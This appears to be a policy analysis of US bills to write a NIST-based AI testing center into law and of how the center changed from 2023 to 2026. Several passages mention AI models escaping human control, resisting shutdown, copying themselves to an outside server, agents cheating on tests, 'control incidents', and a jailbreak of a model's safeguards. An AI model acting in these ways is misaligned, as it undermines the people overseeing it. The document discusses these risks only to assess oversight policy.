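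Writing the center into law would protect it much less from a later majority in Congress than from a Secretary of Commerce, because Congress could leave the statute unchanged and appropriate almost no money for the center. If the law also required the center to publish reports on named tests, the effect of such a cut would at least be visible, because the reports would stop.

Stack thinks purpose clauses help entrench a policy, and that specific clauses do so more firmly than vague ones. That is persuasive for a regulator, whose rules end up in court. But for a laboratory that mostly decides what to study, duties, prohibitions and funding would entrench a policy more than purpose clauses would.

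Prohibitions would also be easier to enforce than duties. If Congress barred the center from making rules and it made one, an AI company bound by the rule would have an obvious injury and a discrete action to challenge. If the center neglected a duty to test for loss of control, few people would have standing to sue, even though the public would have more at stake than any company. So even if a statute stated limits and duties equally clearly, it could be more reliable at keeping the center from regulating industry than at making it protect the public.

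All these provisions reflect what Congress agreed to in the year it passed them. Section 271 still reflects the concerns of 1988. If Congress had passed a law for the center in 2024, it would probably have kept the word "safety" in the center's name. A law passed in December 2026 would need the support of the present majorities, while a bill in 2027 would go before a new Congress and the same President.

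Supporters of a safety mission therefore have reason to wait if they expect a better bargain later, and to act now if they expect a worse one. They lose less by waiting if the bill on offer contains little more than purposes. A later Secretary could revive loss-of-control tests despite a clause about American leadership, and the present one could end them despite a clause about safety. If the bill contains a firm duty to run those tests, supporters could lose several years of results by waiting. If it forbids the center to publish the results, a later Secretary who wanted to publish them would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

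## What the bills to codify the body inside NIST would write into law

None of the bills to codify the center would firmly require testing whether models escape human control. The bill that has advanced furthest in this Congress, H.R. 9363, would require some testing of American models and a yearly comparison with foreign ones. It would also bar every level of government from regulating a company using information the company gives the center.

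Members of Congress have written these bills in two rounds. In 2024, senators introduced S. 4178, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (FAIIA) (U.S. Senate, 2024). Senators Cantwell and Young later rewrote it as a substitute, an amendment that replaces a bill's whole text. In the House, Representative Obernolte introduced H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (AIARA), the same year. Tsalidis and Klein (2024) compare the two bills in *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI.

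Senators reintroduced their bill in February 2026 as S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Obernolte and Representative Trahan circulated a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which included a section on the center. Later that month, Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). His committee then adopted a new version, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), and made three smaller changes to it.

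| Text | Body and host | Purposes | Main duties | Powers denied | Sunset and authorized sum | "Safety" in the provisions on the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4178, 2024 substitute | AI Safety Institute, in NIST | Help firms and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Assess AI systems, support adversarial testing, develop test methods | Relies on voluntary cooperation | Lapsed in January 2025 | In the name |
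| H.R. 9497, 2024 | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, under NIST's Director | Advance the measurement of AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety | Evaluate AI systems, research test methods, help agencies reduce risks | Relies on voluntary cooperation | Lapsed in January 2025 | In the purposes and duties |
| S. 3952, 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in NIST | Same as the S. 4178 substitute | 17 functions, including assessing AI systems and examining safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons | No new enforcement power | None for the center | Gone |
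| H.R. 9363, as drafted | Center for AI Security and Innovation, in NIST | Measure risks, support information exchange, "ensure" US leadership | Evaluate US and foreign models, publish standards, compare countries | No regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement power | 5 years; $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Gone |
| H.R. 9363, as amended | Same | Same, but "support activities to ensure" US leadership | Same, without publishing standards; adds AI agents, interpretability and, optionally, autonomous AI research | Same | Same | Gone |
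| Great American AI Act draft, section 102 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in Commerce | Ensure US leadership, speed secure adoption, improve security, reduce national security risks, help firms adopt best practices | 27 duties, including evaluating models and licensing auditors | No general ban on regulating | 3 years; $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | In a duty to advise on AI safety |

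### How "safety" dropped out

The word "safe" began to disappear from the Senate bill while Joe Biden was still president. Under the April 2024 text, the institute would have researched "system and model safety" and developed practices for the "safe development, deployment, and use" of AI. The substitute, according to Tsalidis and Klein, replaced "safe" with "reliable and secure", and S. 3952 uses only "secure".

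The definition of red-teaming, or testing a system by attacking it, also became shorter. The April 2024 definition included a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which fairly describes what a test for loss of control looks for. S. 3952 defines red-teaming only as structured adversarial testing, which still permits such a search but no longer specifies one. The sponsors renamed the center, but its mission statement hardly changed between the 2024 substitute and S. 3952.

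The House bills changed more between 2024 and 2026. The 2024 bill, H.R. 9497, made safety part of the center's mission and had it coordinate federal research on AI safety. Its aim, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee*, was American leadership in research, development and evaluation of "the robustness, resilience, and safety of" AI systems. The 2026 bill, H.R. 9363, has nearly the same official title without those words. The aim of national leadership therefore dates from 2024, but it has since widened from making AI safe to AI systems in general.

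Congress can authorize safety work without using the word "safety". The first activity in H.R. 9363 is to measure "risks related to artificial intelligence systems", and a model that resists its operators is such a risk. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who cosponsored the bill, tried to name such risks explicitly. Her proposal, the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), would have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to a list of threats in the bill. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Foushee withdrew the amendment, but it also covered risks to children, so the withdrawal is only weak evidence that the committee opposed work on misalignment.

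The committee adopted three amendments that bring back part of the subject. One, from Bill Foster of Illinois, adds standards for testing AI agents. Another, from Foushee, covers tests that help people understand why a model behaves as it does.

The third amendment, from George Whitesides of California, concerns AI that carries out AI research by itself. People who worry about loss of control consider this especially dangerous because models might then improve faster than anyone could check them. In its summary, the House Science Committee describes the amendment as giving the center a task, but the text the committee adopted is weaker. It adds autonomous AI research to the risks that voluntary testing agreements may cover, but only "as considered practicable and appropriate".

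### What H.R. 9363 would require

Obernolte's bill, as introduced, required the center to "ensure continued leadership" in AI research, development and evaluation. The substitute changed this to "support activities to ensure" it, and the three later amendments kept that wording. The change is more realistic, because no office with $20 million a year can ensure a country's leadership in AI. It also gives a Secretary slightly less reason to argue that leadership must come before everything else.

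Still, the change is small. Leadership remains one of three activities that the center "shall carry out", alongside measuring risks and helping people exchange information about them, and the bill does not rank the three. The leadership duty is too broad for a court to enforce, but it would give officials a secure legal basis for work that helps American firms. The risks that the center must measure include "economic security risks", which the bill does not define, so an official could count a Chinese lead in AI as one.

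The duties would belong to the center's director, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint through the head of NIST. One duty would be to evaluate and improve defenses against seven threats, including jailbreaks, tampering and supply-chain attacks. Foushee's two additions would have mattered because most of these threats involve an adversary.

The center would also set up a process for **voluntary testing agreements**. A developer could let the center run classified or unclassified tests for risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The substitute excludes developers located in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the countries covered by the definition of "foreign adversary" it borrows. A company that refused to sign would face no penalty. The center already has such agreements, so the clause would mostly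 write current practice into law.

The duty to evaluate models from both the United States and foreign adversaries is more valuable for safety. Tsalidis and Klein had worried that a body under either 2024 bill might end up writing standards for tests that other people ran. H.R. 9363 plainly requires the center to evaluate models, and a director who tested only Chinese ones would break the law. But the bill doesn't specify the number, dates or subjects of the tests.

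This duty applies to "covered" AI systems, which the director must define within 180 days. As introduced, the bill left the definition to NIST and the center. Under the substitute, they must coordinate with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Director of National Intelligence and the government's cybersecurity agency, and the definition must identify systems "with national or economic security implications". Those would probably include every frontier model. The director could also evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system", so a narrow definition would not prevent tests of other systems.

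**Publication** of evaluations is optional under the bill, which says the director "may" publish them. An administration could tell the director to withhold bad news about an American model without breaking any rule in the bill. The original text required the center to publish standards, guidelines and best practices. The substitute removed that duty and has the center support NIST's laboratories in developing them. It also requires the center's publications to go through NIST's normal internal review, as far as the director finds this practicable and appropriate. Such a review can improve a report but can also delay it.

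The closest thing to a firm, dated duty in H.R. 9363 is an annual report, which the Secretary must send to the House and Senate committees that oversee NIST within 90 days of the President's budget. The report must compare the capabilities of American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries. The bill would thus require a comparison with China every year, but it would not require any test of an American model. The report must also assess new capabilities that may affect national or economic security, and the Secretary could use that part to warn Congress about models that act against their operators' wishes. The bill does not require the Secretary to make the report public.

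The bill would also let the director take part in any White House process on AI policy and send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. This responds to a real problem, since the White House reportedly made major decisions about new models in 2026 with little input from the center. A director could use this access to warn of a danger that the Secretary preferred to ignore. But the director would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, and so could be fired for doing this.

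### The information bar

H.R. 9363 would exempt information a company gives the center from freedom-of-information requests and bar the center from publishing it without the company's consent. It would also prohibit any federal, state, local or tribal government from using the information "to regulate an activity" of that company related to the information. The three committee amendments did not change this rule, and NIST's existing AI section has no equivalent.

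The argument for voluntary access depends on companies believing that being candid with the center will not be used against them, and the prohibition would give them a legal reason to believe it. On paper, the prohibition would separate the center's testing from the Secretary's power to restrict exports.

The drawback is that the bar on using companies' disclosures to regulate them has no exception for emergencies. Suppose a company tells the center that an unreleased model has copied itself to an outside server, then decides to release the model anyway. The director could urge the company to wait, alert the National Security Council and help agencies protect their own networks. But no agency could use the company's disclosure to order a delay. A new federal regulator like those proposed in other bills would need its own source of evidence, or a law that overrode the bar.

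The bar covers information "shared with or provided to" the director by a company, but it is unclear how much that includes. A company's list of known weaknesses clearly qualifies. A test result is harder to classify, because the center produces it using a model that the company lent. The company would argue that the result comes from shared information. The government would answer that Congress let the director publish evaluations, so it must have considered them separate from what companies provide. The second reading seems to me to fit the text better, but a cautious government lawyer might not want to rely on it.

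If the bar had been law when the government imposed export controls in June 2026, it would have made the controls harder to justify without ruling them out. A rule that stops a developer from offering a model abroad regulates one of the developer's activities, so the developer would have had a good argument that the controls were illegal if officials had relied on weaknesses it disclosed to the center. The bar would not have applied if officials had relied on intelligence reports, published scores or their own use of a public model. A developer might also have struggled to bring the case, since federal export-control law exempts most such decisions from the usual form of judicial review.

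The bar could also influence officials before they made a decision. A department that wanted to stay free to impose controls might keep the center's confidential findings from the officials who write the controls, so that no company could claim those officials had used its information. They would then decide without some of the government's best evidence.

The protection applies only to the organization that shared the information. The bill covers organizations that can evaluate advanced models as well as those that develop them, so an outside testing group could give the center its findings about a developer's model. The bill would stop governments from using those findings to regulate the testing group, but apparently not from using them to regulate the developer.

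S. 3952 takes a different and possibly more restrictive approach. Only the center and the company could see material that the company provided voluntarily and considered confidential. Other agencies could receive aggregated information with identifying details removed. The bill does not expressly forbid regulation, but agencies can't base regulations on material they can't see. The restriction would also affect agencies that want to help. The center might have to withhold a company's own account of a biological weapons risk from the Department of Homeland Security, even though the department belongs to the center's testing task force.

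The Great American AI Act draft has nearly the same bar as H.R. 9363, but the bar fits awkwardly with the rest of the draft's section on the center. Under that section, the center would receive audits of frontier developers and refer problems to the Attorney General for enforcement. A developer facing a penalty would probably argue that some of the evidence came from information it had given the center under the same section.

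### Money, expiry and a possible move

H.R. 9363 would authorize twice the center's current maximum funding. At the committee's June meeting, Obernolte said $20 million a year was too little for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, Roll Call reported. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher amount and promised to work on it.

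Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit of 15 specially recruited technical experts, whose pay could be as high as the Vice President's. The limit matters because the center has to compete with AI companies for staff. S. 3952 would instead raise the corresponding limit for all of NIST from 15 to 30.

The center's section in H.R. 9363 would expire five years after it became law. If the President signed the bill in December 2026, the section would end in December 2031, about three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money. A Secretary could keep the center going by executive action, as Secretaries have done since 2023, but the duty to evaluate American models would end, along with the director's place in White House discussions and the information bar. The bill has no provision for secrets already shared with the center, which could make companies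 less candid in the final year.

S. 3952 sets no expiry date for the center, while the Great American AI Act draft would give it three years. The draft would override state laws on developing AI models for the same period, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. An expiry date would allow Congress to let the center lapse without passing a new law if the leadership aim turned it toward promoting American products. But it would also allow opponents to end the center's statutory protection by blocking a renewal, even if the center had become good at finding dangerous behavior.

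H.R. 9363 also allows but does not require the Secretary to study moving the center out of NIST. The Secretary could consider transferring it to another Commerce Department agency or making it a separate agency within the department, but would not have to consider the Energy Department or an independent commission. The bill sets no deadline for the study, but the Secretary would have to send it to the two oversight committees within 30 days of finishing it.

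The Secretary could already order such a study, so the clause adds little legal authority, but it suggests that the sponsors are not committed to keeping the center in NIST permanently. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in early June put the center in the Commerce Department without naming NIST as its host, and H.R. 9363 put it in NIST about two weeks later. The substitute also widened what the Secretary could recommend after the study, from additional authority for the center to "any other change", which includes taking authority away.

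### Where each bill would put the center in the law

H.R. 9363 would put the center in NIST without amending the NIST Act. It would add a section to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which is in a different chapter of title 15. NIST's 1988 purposes are written as the purposes of "this chapter", so by their own terms they would not govern the new section. The center would instead carry out the three activities that H.R. 9363 assigns to it.

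The separation would not be complete, because H.R. 9363 does not give the center a general power to sign contracts or accept gifts. The center would presumably use NIST's powers, which must serve the 1988 purposes. For contracts, it might instead use the separate power in NIST's AI section, which is probably tied to the purposes of the same 2020 law that H.R. 9363 would amend. The center could then justify a contract for testing a model by citing its own activities.

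Unlike the House bill, S. 3952 would add the center to the NIST Act, as section 22B, directly after the existing AI section. This would bring the center under the 1988 purposes by default, including those on competitiveness, even though its mission in the Senate bill looks less commercial than in the House bill because it is about voluntary best practices and has no leadership aim. The House bill would leave out most of the competitiveness purposes and add a leadership aim of its own.

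Each chamber made the same choice in 2024, when the S. 4178 substitute used the NIST Act and H.R. 9497 used the 2020 law. Negotiators combining the bills could pair the House's separate chapter with the Senate's mission, which would give the center no express competitiveness purpose. Or they could put the House's leadership aim into the NIST Act, where it would reinforce the purposes from 1988. Purposes have little legal force over a laboratory's priorities, so either choice would probably matter less than the center's duties.

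### Two directors under the same law

If H.R. 9363 became law, a director who wanted to do more safety work could test any model she considered relevant, including for resistance to shutdown. The committee's amendments would also support research on agents and interpretability. She could publish the results after internal review, and she could also take them to the National Security Council.

The body could not make a company provide a model, and it would have no regulatory or enforcement power even if the test results were alarming. It would have to keep a company's information private unless the company agreed to release it. It would also have to spend part of a small budget assessing how far American and foreign capabilities differ, which the bill requires separately from the Secretary's annual report.

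A less obvious obstacle is the rule that she avoid "unnecessary duplication" with NIST's existing AI section. Congress put research on the "safety and robustness" of AI systems in that section, so a superior who disliked her project could say it belonged to NIST's other laboratories. She could answer that the duplication was necessary, but she would be arguing with the people who set her budget.

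A director who wanted to do less would face fewer constraints. He would have to keep measuring risks, keep a process open for voluntary agreements and continue to evaluate some American models, but he could meet those duties with a few cybersecurity tests a year. The bill would not require him to test for loss of control or to publish any results, and he could decide that tests of autonomous AI research were not "practicable and appropriate".

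Under S. 3952, he would have even more freedom. The center's 17 functions range from assessing AI systems to listing high-priority occupations for training, and almost all are broad enough to satisfy with modest effort. The bill's more specific testing duties belong to a separate program that NIST and the Energy Department would run together for up to seven years. That program would have to give priority to security vulnerabilities, including models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own. The two agencies would decide which other capabilities to include.

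Congress could constrain the second director more by amending H.R. 9363 to require an annual test of American frontier models for attempts to evade control, add Foushee's two threats to the list, and require at least a summary of each result. These changes would not give the center regulatory power or force companies to cooperate, but they would make it harder for the sponsors to keep the unanimous support they had in June.

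### Where the bills stand

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9497 by voice vote in September 2024. Cantwell reported S. 4178 from committee to the full Senate on December 18, about two weeks before the Congress ended and both bills lapsed.

S. 3952 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on February 26, 2026, and public reporting shows no vote on it since. The House Science Committee advanced H.R. 9363 in June by a vote of 29 to 0, but no report shows a vote by the full House. The text may still change. For example, its table of contents calls the body the "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", although the section itself uses the new name. No separate bill includes the Great American AI Act draft's section on the center, because Obernolte and Trahan's later FRONTIER Act gave the licensing of auditors to an Under Secretary.

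Congress could also pass these bills as part of the annual defense authorization act, which it used to give NIST its AI section in January 2021. As of December 5, 2026, no public report shows that negotiators have added any version of these bills to this year's act. If they did, they would have to choose between the House's chapter and the Senate's.

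## How the body changed without a law of its own, 2023 to 2026

Officials have already redirected the center in the way that supporters of a law fear. Since 2023 they have renamed it twice, rewritten its tasks, pushed out a director after four days and given other agencies the lead on work it was already doing. Congress did not change the purposes in the NIST Act during that time, so those purposes alone cannot explain why the center changed, though they may have made some of the changes easier to defend.

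### Two mission documents

The Commerce Department published AISI's strategic vision in May 2024, six months after the institute began. According to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024), its goals were to advance the science of AI safety, demonstrate and spread safe practices, and support coordination on safety around the world. NIST based the plan on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) reported that the institute was to cover risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

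On June 3, 2025, Secretary Lutnick gave the renamed center six tasks, listed in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

| Subject | AISI, May 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall role | Advance the science, practice and adoption of AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI | Replaced |
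| Risks | National security, public safety, individual rights | National security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Narrowed |
| Testing | Test advanced models to find and assess new risks | Test models under voluntary agreements with developers | Kept, with a narrower aim |
| Guidance | Guidelines for assessing and reducing risks | Guidelines for measuring and improving security, and help for industry with voluntary standards | Kept, with a narrower aim |
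| Foreign AI | Not among the three goals | Compare American and adversary systems, track foreign adoption, look for backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Work abroad | Support global coordination on AI safety | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and ensure American dominance of standards | Redirected |

Most of the activities survived the change of name, and testers may have run many of the same experiments before and after it. Anthropic kept giving them its models, and its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes an ongoing partnership with access at several stages of development.

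The reasons for running them changed much more. Lutnick left out public safety and individual rights, and he gave the center the diplomatic task of arguing against foreign AI rules on behalf of American companies. That task is trade promotion and has little to do with measurement, however good the center's laboratory work is.

One of the new tasks comes close to a test for loss of control, since it requires the center to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but it applies only to adversaries' systems. Faulty training could also lead an American model to conceal what it was doing, and none of the six tasks mentions looking for that. A director who wanted to look anyway could cite Lutnick's more general promise to identify vulnerabilities and threats in systems from "the U.S. and abroad".

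Lutnick said he was acting under President Trump's direction and cited no statute. He did not need to cite one, because Section 271 is broad enough to cover both documents, though the 2025 version is closer to the section's emphasis on American industry.

### Changes before and after the new name

The shift had started months earlier. In early 2025, news outlets reported staff cuts at NIST that threatened the institute in particular, because it was barely a year old and recent hires are the easiest federal employees to dismiss. It is unclear how many people the institute lost. Observers at the time expected it to move from AI safety to "AI acceleration", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

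In March 2025, Wired reported that the agreement outside organizations sign to join the institute's research consortium had been revised to remove "AI safety" from the work expected of members and add economic competitiveness. This was three months before Lutnick announced anything, and it required no vote or public hearing. By 2026 NIST was describing a consortium, apparently the same one or its successor, that would focus on "AI innovation and adoption". Its six task groups still work on measurement and evaluation.

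The second renaming, in the fall of 2026, meant much less. On September 29 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which introduced "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI. NASA is changing its wording under the same order, according to an updated version of Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). NIST lists the same six tasks under the center's new name, with "SI" in place of "AI" and small changes to the wording about which NIST staff will help. The center was renamed to match the government's new term, so the new name does not indicate a change in its direction.

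### The evaluations of Chinese models

The center's best-known publications compare Chinese models with American ones. The first, from September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four reference models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued interim findings*. Trump had ordered the evaluation in his AI Action Plan. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center reported that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned about censorship.

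Unlike performance and security, which are properties of a model, adoption is mostly a fact about the market. It also matters for risk, because an insecure model does more damage if many people use it. Lutnick explicitly read the report in commercial terms, calling it a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI", as quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

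In April 2026 the center tested a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and concluded that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months. The center also compared its cost on seven benchmarks with that of GPT-5.4 mini, which it chose as the most cost-competitive American model. DeepSeek was cheaper on five. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

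The cost result counts against the idea that the center only produces advertising. In 2025 it listed cost among DeepSeek's weaknesses, and seven months later it published numbers that could help sell a Chinese model. But measuring how many months one country is behind another is still a competitiveness exercise, even when the measurement is honest. Someone deciding whether to install DeepSeek V4 needs to know how well it works and how easily an attacker could hijack it. Knowing the age of the equivalent American model helps very little with that decision.

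The center later assessed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that Z.ai released in June and August 2026. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, cited reports that the center no longer published findings on content manipulation in Chinese models. He objected that this left the government less able to judge the danger of disinformation (Khanna 2026). A commercial motive does not explain the omission well, because evidence that Chinese models distort information would help American firms sell their own models.

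### Sorting the center's work

Because the same test can serve several missions, one workable way to sort the publications is by their main subject, ignoring officials' motives. Work counts as safety if it mainly concerns harm that a model causes without an adversary, as security if it mainly concerns attackers, misuse or foreign threats, and as competitiveness if it mainly compares countries or promotes the use of American products. Papers that only improve the science of testing, such as the center's guidance on the statistics of evaluations, fit none of these categories and are not counted.

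| Work | Main subject | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of unreleased models with Britain's institute, 2024 | Security | The same access could reveal harmful behavior that nobody asked for |
| Research on hijacking AI agents | Security | NIST also uses it to show that Chinese models are more vulnerable |
| Research on agents that cheat on tests | Safety | The immediate aim is more accurate scores |
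| DeepSeek evaluation, 2025 | Competitiveness | The security findings help anyone who uses the models |
| Initiative on standards for AI agents, 2026 | Competitiveness | Secure operation is one of its aims, beside wide adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, 2026 | Competitiveness | It reported a cost advantage for the Chinese model |
| Guidance on incidents with AI agents, October 2026 | Safety | Two security agencies helped write it |
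| Draft guide to measuring uplift, November 2026 | Unclear | The method can measure help with weapons or gains in productivity |

AISI's work differed less from CAISI's than their mission documents suggest. Even with a broad safety mission, AISI spent much of its effort on misuse and on getting past safeguards, which count as security under this rule. The largest change was that national comparisons began in 2025.

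The clearest piece of safety work, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), came out 16 months after the word "safety" was removed from the body's name. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that undermine its operator's limits or human oversight. The definition follows the line between safety and security almost exactly, because it excludes cases where an attacker hijacked the agent and the agent was therefore following somebody's instructions.

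The document advises companies to prepare for such incidents, watch for them, be able to stop them, and report them to the government. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, described it as advice on "rogue" agents. The center only advises companies on how to respond when a model escapes its limits, and does not report whether any particular company's model would do so.

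In May 2026, NIST's cybersecurity program brought together more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents, including those caused by malfunction or unintended actions. It published the findings in November (outlined in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). This was partly safety work, but the center didn't run it, so NIST's interest in the subject would probably outlast the center.

### Two directors in three months

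In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the center. The White House removed him four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House acted after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward the company.

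His successor, Chris Fall, announced expanded testing agreements with developers on May 5, adding Google, Microsoft and xAI as partners. He said the agreements would help the center "scale our work in the public interest". Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of the three companies' agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported. Fall resigned in July after about three months in the job, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily.

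The agreements are the only development of 2026 in which the center took the lead. They probably rest on NIST's ordinary power to make research agreements, and the companies were free to refuse. Nothing in the NIST Act protected the people who negotiated them, because no statute mentions the center and its head serves only as long as superiors allow.

### The June order and the halt to publication

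On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models before release. A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses first.

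Trump gave the job of running this system to the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), although the center had tested models before release since 2024. The three agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring how well models carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered. The order does not name the center, but it gives the Secretary of Commerce a consulting role through NIST's director.

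Another part of the order also leaves out NIST, which has run the government's public catalog of software flaws for years. Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse for finding such flaws and distributing fixes, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director.

Trump issued the order under his general authority as President and named no particular statute. The order states that its review section does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The NSA therefore has no more legal power under this system to make a company hand over a model than the center had in May.

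Officials disagreed about the arrangement. Some thought the order assigned a new group to do what the center was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. The Journal called the order a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, cites reports that some officials wanted the traditional security agencies to take charge of national security work on AI.

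Within days, Cairncross and others reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations. On June 30 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked for publication to resume. He addressed his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rather than to the Secretary of Commerce or the director of NIST, who formally supervise the center. The title of his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), continues with the reason, which is to keep America's competitive edge. Budd was citing competitiveness to argue for publishing evaluations that White House officials concerned with security had wanted to keep secret.

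The halt was either short or selective, because NIST later posted the center's assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both of which Z.ai released after the reported instruction. Apart from a joint project with Britain's institute, all the evaluations of individual models that NIST has listed since then are of Chinese models. Critics would expect this pattern from a body that leans toward industry. A simple security rule would also produce it, since an agency has less reason to protect secrets about a foreign model that anyone can download than about an American one that its developer shared in confidence.

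### The export controls of June 12

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected organizations. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent a letter, signed by Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no immediate, reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

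The letter used two powers, neither of them related to the NIST Act. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second comes from a regulation that lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require licenses when goods or technology might reach foreign military intelligence services.

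Both uses were new and legally doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the bureau power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the bureau lacked it. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the controls.

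Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the legal authorities, technical evaluations and standards behind the decision, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). One of the four was Representative Obernolte, the main House sponsor of codification.

The center's role in this was technical. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the center's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in reporting that verdict. The center had reportedly been under orders to stop publishing since early June, so the public learned of its researchers' opinion from Anthropic.

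Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on June 26 and withdrew them on June 30. He justified the withdrawal by citing a Bureau of Industry and Security evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The center's results may have contributed to that evaluation, since Lutnick told it in a 2025 statement to coordinate with the bureau. But the known trigger for the controls was a report from Amazon, and no public evidence shows that the center recommended them or that the department based them on anything Anthropic had told the center in confidence.

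Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work beside the evaluators, and significant computing power for government testing and research. Those resources could be very useful to a center with a small budget, but they would also make the testers more dependent on a company they test.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its job is to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers. Clayton may let the companies set up their own organization to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Writing such standards with industry is close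 to what Lutnick had told the center to do.

The Force's December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside auditors seems to rest on the accord and the government's influence over the companies, not on a regulatory statute. The companies had reason to take the deadline seriously, because they had seen in June what the government could do to a model without a statute written for AI.

The center has no known role in setting or enforcing the deadline, but its October guidance, published 12 days after Trump announced the Force, recommends that developers work with independent auditors and evaluators. It is unclear whether the Force took the idea from the center. If it did, the center influenced policy much as NIST often does, by writing advice that a more powerful body turned into a demand.

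### What could explain each turn

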